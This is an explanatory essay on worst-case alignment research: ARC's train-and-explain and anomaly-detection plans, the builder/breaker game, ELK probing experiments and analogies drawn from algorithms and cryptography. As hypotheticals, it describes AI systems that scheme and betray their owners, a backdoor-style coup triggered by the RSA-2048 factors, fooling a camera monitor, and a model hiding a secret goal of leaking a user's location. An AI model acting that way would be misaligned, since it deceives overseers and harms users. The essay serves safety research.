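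Even if an explanation of a network exists, obfuscation may make it impossible to find in the finished weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore wants to build the explanation while the network trains, recording each piece of structure as it appears, so that nobody has to undo the obfuscation later. In the version of the principle that ARC calls "train and explain", the explaining algorithm gets the same random numbers as the training algorithm and takes at most a constant factor longer. If it takes exactly as long, it doubles the cost of training, an increase ARC considers small if it avoids catastrophe.

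One practical problem is that companies often build on a model they have already trained. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, understood ARC's position to be that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask a company to start from scratch.

ARC's estimators so far work best on networks with random weights, which is an average-case result. Trained networks are very unusual compared with random ones. *A Mike's-Eye View*, one researcher's personal account, describes an attempt to turn these worst-case instances into average-case ones. A network that is unusual among random networks may be quite typical of the networks some other process produces. If the explanation describes that process, an estimator that works on its typical products should also work on the trained network.

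AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, shows why explaining a trained model is difficult. A short program with the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, completely determines AlphaZero's weights. But running that program means repeating the whole training, so the explanation may also need longer programs that run faster. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls much of this half-baked and admits that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example. ARC has also mostly set aside anomaly detection, because nobody has stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

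### Matolcsi's doubts and Christiano's reply

Matolcsi left ARC because he no longer believed in the plan, and in 2025 he put its chance of success at about 0%. By his account, others at ARC usually said 10–20%. He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" only because its training text did. But if ARC also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked" without explanation, it has explained nothing that matters for safety, and Matolcsi saw no way to decide which facts need explaining.

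Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs that line for anything purely computational, because it now aims to explain all of it. Only facts about the outside data count as brute facts, and there the method should prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method wouldn't accept it as a brute fact. This answers Matolcsi's question, but it gives ARC much more to explain, and Christiano concedes that the agenda now looks a lot more ambitious.

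It also depends on everything computational having a reasonably short explanation, and Matolcsi mentions a case that should worry ARC, the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. That committed ARC to the view that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation.

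Anomaly detection is also difficult because it is unclear what counts as a "usual" reason. In Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a robber sends nanobots to take the diamond and the AI shoots them down with its own nanobots. The diamond is safe, but not for any reason found in the clean cases, so the method may raise a false alarm. The method may also miss a real betrayal, since an AI that has been scheming all along might betray its owners for the same reason it usually acts, to gain power.

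Christiano now suggests using an estimator to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. In a comment under his *Returning to ARC* (2026), he expects this probability to jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless an investigation wouldn't reveal the takeover. That exception is the same problem as in the diamond example, where the camera still shows the diamond after it has been stolen. He says the approach is far from bulletproof.

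Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) adds a counterexample from Christiano himself. In it, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, and then attempts a coup. Any distribution of inputs that people write down in advance will give the right factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be so close to zero that training against it would hardly change the model. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted that it would need a more sophisticated method and didn't have one.

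### Networks small enough to print

ARC's own tests are on a much smaller scale. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC has studied three of them closely:

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
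| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as good as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not competitive with sampling |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network computes a simple linear formula, and checked each region. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this doesn't work for the largest network. In that network, they found several neurons that track the largest number seen so far, or the largest with one position left out. That was enough to design a better network by hand, with 99% accuracy, but not to predict the accuracy of the trained one. Predicting accuracy is an unusually strict test of understanding, which many attractive accounts of how a network works would fail. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described matching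 sampling on such networks as surprisingly difficult.

Random networks are easier than trained ones, so ARC hopes to start with them and then adapt its methods to each step of training. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) opened a contest to predict random networks' average outputs within a fixed amount of computation. ARC's methods already beat sampling on very wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows. The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers, and the next round used 32 and offered $50,000, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*. Even a clear win in that round would not show that the methods work on trained networks, where the 432-parameter case remains unsolved.

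Christiano came back to lead ARC in 2026 knowing all this. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that everything a network computes has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. His 2021 estimate of 25–50% was for finding a convincing algorithm on paper, so the two aren't directly comparable. He still considers the work a good gamble, because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, because it is now pursuing a specific technical bet that can be proved wrong.

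## When to demand the worst case, and when not to

ARC demands the worst case partly because doing so makes research faster. Researchers can reject a method with a single failure story, without running the experiments needed to describe how it behaves in practice. Christiano and colleagues think they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. They can also use simple test cases like the Bayes net, because a method that has to work in every plausible situation has to work in the simple ones too. This only makes it faster to reject proposals, though, since a proposal that survives one failure story still has to survive the others.

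ARC's other reason for demanding the worst case is that a method relying on people outsmarting AI systems might work up to roughly human level and fail soon afterwards, before anyone has a replacement. Today's models may be too weak for the problem to show up in advance. A method that works whatever a model learns wouldn't depend on what future AI looks like or how fast it arrives.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects at best some convincing arguments and some years in which people look for a failure story without finding one, not a proof of safety. Experiments would still have to show, for example, whether the method needs 1.01 times or 101 times the resources of ordinary training. He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted people to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time.

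### Choosing and sampling

None of this implies that the worst case is likely. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, has distinguished several reasons for assuming the worst that people often confuse. His main distinction is between an adversary that chooses a bad option and a process that might reach one by chance.

Suppose one plan in a million would cause a disaster that human reviewers can't spot. An AI that picked a plan at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of picking a disastrous one. A misaligned AI that searches ten million plans for a way to cause the disaster will find about ten. Safety against this AI depends on whether any such plan exists, so blocking nine of the ten achieves very little.

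Gradient descent, by contrast, doesn't optimize for misalignment, so it matters how often training produces a dangerous model. A dangerous model that training never produces can't hurt anyone. If one training run in 1,000 would end in a deceptive model, the risk from a single run is 0.1%, and a change that prevents nine tenths of those outcomes cuts the risk to 0.01%.

"Common" has to mean likely to result from training, because training favours whatever scores well. In the ELK example with 10 wrong labels out of 1,000, the human simulator outscored the direct translator, so training could produce a human simulator even if very few possible reporters were human simulators.

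In the ELK rounds, the breaker wins if training could produce a bad reporter, even though no adversary chooses the reporter. The wish for a general method justifies this rule. Cryptographers assume for a similar reason that an eavesdropper reads every message. Usually nobody does, but a scheme that works under that assumption also works when there is no eavesdropper.

Small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the people who label an AI's training data and poison the data, but he thinks there may be 100 similarly plausible stories. If each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. To bring that below 1%, each risk would have to fall to about 0.01%. If all 100 failures instead had one cause and always happened together, the total risk would still be 1%.

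Another reason is that effort may help most in bad scenarios. Suppose the chance of success, p, rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. A little extra progress then raises p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work helps about 25 times as much at even odds. People should therefore prepare for worlds where the odds are closer to even, which are worse than expected for someone who expects success and better than expected for someone who expects disaster.

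When a builder objects that a failure story is far-fetched, the right answer depends on why the breaker assumed the worst case. If there is an adversary, the builder has to show that the adversary couldn't find the bad option. If training only samples from the options, the two should argue about how likely the bad one is. If the aim is a general method, the builder can object that the assumption makes the problem impossible.

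### What a worst-case guarantee is worth

A method's average loss across situations can't exceed its largest loss, whatever the probabilities of the situations, so if the loss never exceeds 5, the average is also at most 5. A low average doesn't guarantee a low maximum, because a very large loss in a rare situation can have little effect on the average.

Choosing the method with the smallest worst-case loss is known as minimax. It can be a poor choice:

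| Method | Loss in 99% of cases | Loss in 1% of cases | Worst loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 11 | 11 | 1.1 |

Minimax picks A, which loses 1 less than B in the rare case and 9 more in every other case. B has the lower average loss if the probability of the rare case is below 90%. But if an adversary picks the situation, B loses 11 every time and A is better. A may also be better if a loss of 11 means an irreversible catastrophe and a loss of 10 doesn't.

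A worst-case standard can also apply to regret, which is how much worse a method does than the best available method in the same situation. A's regret reaches 9, while B's never exceeds 1, so B is better by this standard. ARC's requirement that a method be competitive has a similar effect. It rules out never building any AI, which would avoid egregious misalignment in every situation but isn't competitive.

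### Fifty years of the simplex method

Linear programming means making some quantity, such as profit, as large as possible within limits that are all linear. The permitted solutions form a shape with flat faces, and if a best solution exists, one can be found at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges, improving the quantity as it goes. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a squashed cube on which Dantzig's version visits every corner. The cube has 2ᵈ corners in d dimensions, so a problem with 50 variables could take about 10¹⁵ steps.

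That is a counterexample to "the simplex method is always fast", but people kept using the method because it is nearly always fast on real problems. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) still describes it as an essential part of all linear programming software.

In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that another algorithm, the ellipsoid method, always finishes in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) recounts that the method typically ran at close to its worst-case speed, and much slower than the simplex method in practice. Switching to it because of the guarantee would have been the same mistake as choosing A over B. But a worst-case guarantee was still a good goal for research. Researchers kept looking for a method that had a polynomial guarantee and also ran well in practice, and in 1984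 Narendra Karmarkar announced such a method.

In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng partly explained the simplex method's success with an approach they called smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses the problem, and then random noise with standard deviation σ slightly changes its numbers. Averaged over the noise, the running time is polynomial even for the adversary's best choice, so small random changes usually eliminate the very slow cases. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) gives their original bound for d variables and n constraints as proportional to σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶. With ten variables, ten constraints and σ = 0.1, that is 10¹⁷¹, which is useless as an estimate of running time. Later work has greatly reduced the exponents. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* argues that the noise doesn't fully explain why the method works on real problems, many of which contain exact zeros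 that random noise would make nonzero.

A breaker can apply the same test to a failure story by asking whether it survives small changes to the test case. The human simulator story does, because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers in a Bayes net. A fragile story still matters if an adversary can deliberately create the conditions it needs. The stakes also differ from those in algorithm analysis, since a user can stop a slow calculation and try another algorithm, but people may not get a second try after an AI takeover.

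### Is the standard impossible to meet?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, expects most such assumptions to make the problem impossible. In prediction, for example, whatever a model has learned from its training data, there is a possible world in which every answer outside that data is the opposite of what it predicts. Steinhardt is more optimistic that assumptions based on experiments will hold all the way to artificial general intelligence.

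A compromise is to assume the worst about only part of the situation. Steinhardt tried this in 2016 with a method that made a few statistical assumptions and assumed the worst about everything else. By his own account, even those assumptions weren't really reasonable, and the method was too brittle in practice.

Some goals suit the worst case better than others. No model can predict well in every possible world, but it is sensible to aim for low regret in all of them. Christiano draws a similar distinction between bridges and software. When asked whether someone should be able to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, he has a gut reaction of wondering why that would be possible. But if unzipping a malicious file makes a computer record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger, he thinks careful programming could have prevented it. An AI that searches for ways to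 kill its developers seems to him more like the unzipping program than the bridge.

One critic objected that programmers know how to prevent such bugs, but nobody can yet write down the equivalent for AI. Christiano's view is based on an intuition, and he lists feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method. Steinhardt's objection is therefore still open, and it is a good reason not to have every researcher work on the worst case.

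### Contorted solutions and cheap experiments

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the game can mislead people even if a solution exists. In the comments under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Turner complains that players rule out one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

In Turner's example, an AI learns from ordinary data and by imitation, and then gets rewards for approaching a diamond. A breaker points out that the AI might learn to model and pursue the reward process instead. Turner conjectures that the AI won't have a detailed model of its own training at that stage, so the first rewards would strengthen its concept of a diamond, and a motive to pursue reward might never develop. The conjecture could be wrong, but researchers could test it by looking inside such an AI to see which concepts the rewards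 strengthen. Turner worries that players conclude "basic reinforcement learning won't work" when they should ask under what conditions it would.

Demski replies that the builder can make this argument, and that if the breaker uncovers a testable assumption, the builder can respond by testing it. Turner partly agrees, and says the complaint was about how Turner remembered people playing the game. They still disagree about how much experiments can show. Demski expects a large enough network to contain the beginnings of a model of its own training from the start, and doubts that tests on today's systems can reveal whether much more capable ones will be different. Turner thinks training will favour simpler motives. Demski says a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out models of the training process would basically solve the problem of deceptive AI, but nobody has found one.

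Demski also describes a probabilistic version of the game, in which the builder claims only that failure is unlikely and states the assumptions behind that claim. The players then have to assess how probable each counterexample is. For example, if the builder says that at least one of several coins will land heads, the breaker can answer that they might all land tails. With 10 coins the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe, but with a billion coins it is negligible. The breaker can also argue that one improbable case suggests many more like it, and that together they are too probable to ignore.

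The builder can then make the case for safety more reliable by adding backup arguments. Demski imagines three assumptions and three arguments for safety, each of which needs a different pair of the assumptions. If only one assumption fails, one argument still holds. If each assumption has an independent 90% chance of being true, a single argument holds with probability 81%, but at least one of the three holds with probability 97%. This version seems better for judging a system that someone is about to use, as long as the players have some basis for their probabilities.

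### Do honest answers carry over to harder questions?

The first ELK strategy was to train on easy questions and hope for honest answers to hard ones. Friedl's theorem does not establish how often that works, but recent experiments provide some evidence.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answers a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully says whether the answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as sharing the user's location with an outside email address, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When asked directly, the model always denied having a secret goal before the fine-tuning and nearly always admitted it afterwards. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0 to 0.98. By asking more questions, they recovered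 between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. These results are encouraging, but the secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so a reporter that simulated a human who had read those instructions would have passed too.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which such methods fail. One of their methods trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They tested it on harder tasks, such as picking the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When they added a remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most of the methods they tried lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less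 than 5 points for most of them. On political statements, the probe's answers followed the statement's political leaning more closely than its truth, even when the prompt was about truth.

Most of these tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and probes sometimes worked better on a larger model. The same kind of probe scored 0.67 at distinguishing safe computer commands from malicious ones on that model and 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can also fail when the model does have the information. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on an easier task scored only 0.57 on a harder counting task, while a probe trained on the counting task scored 0.82.

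These results count against any claim that honesty always carries over, but they also partly support Turner, since experiments can show which cues mislead a method and by how much. In all these experiments, though, the researchers already had the right answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that training on an easier task only shows how a model behaves in that setting. To check whether the training carries over, people need a better way to judge the hard task itself, which ELK was supposed to provide.

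### Cryptography and the stopping rule

Christiano compares his method to early cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only later turned them into exact definitions. Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptographic software library Crypto++, said the comparison had made him a lot more pessimistic and asked why it hadn't done the same to Christiano. Even a security proof can rest on a wrong definition or assumption.

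Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe possible attacks that a security proof doesn't cover, and that the systems stay vulnerable mostly because people don't care enough to fix them. He said concrete cases of subtle and surprising mistakes might make him more pessimistic. He also found the analogy imperfect, because cryptographers defend against adversaries who already exist, while alignment is more about not creating them.

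A good test case came in July 2026 with a much faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to let people verify where a message came from even if attackers have quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had thought, which removes much of its appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the day after the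 announcement.

Both Dai and Christiano can find support in this. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, the regular grid of points on which the scheme is built. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could attack HAWK, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one efficiently. So the failure story already existed, much as Christiano would expect. Under his rule that a story is plausible until proven implausible, it would have counted against HAWK straight away. But the same rule would reject practically all public-key cryptography, because nobody has proved that the problems it relies on are hard. Cryptographers mostly have to settle for problems that many people have tried and failed to solve.

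A failed search for counterexamples is stronger evidence when the searchers are more skilled. Suppose a scheme has an even chance of being sound. If reviewers would catch a flaw 80% of the time, a review that finds nothing raises that chance to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance rises to 56%. "We can't think of a counterexample" is weak evidence without an account of who looked, for how long and with what tools. The problem is worse for alignment, because the AI that a method is supposed to keep honest may be better at finding flaws than the people who approved the method.

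It may also be harder to agree that a flaw in an alignment proposal is real, because nobody can run a story about a future AI to check it. Anthropic could confirm the HAWK attack by running it. Claude also found an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, but that attack would take far too much data to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.
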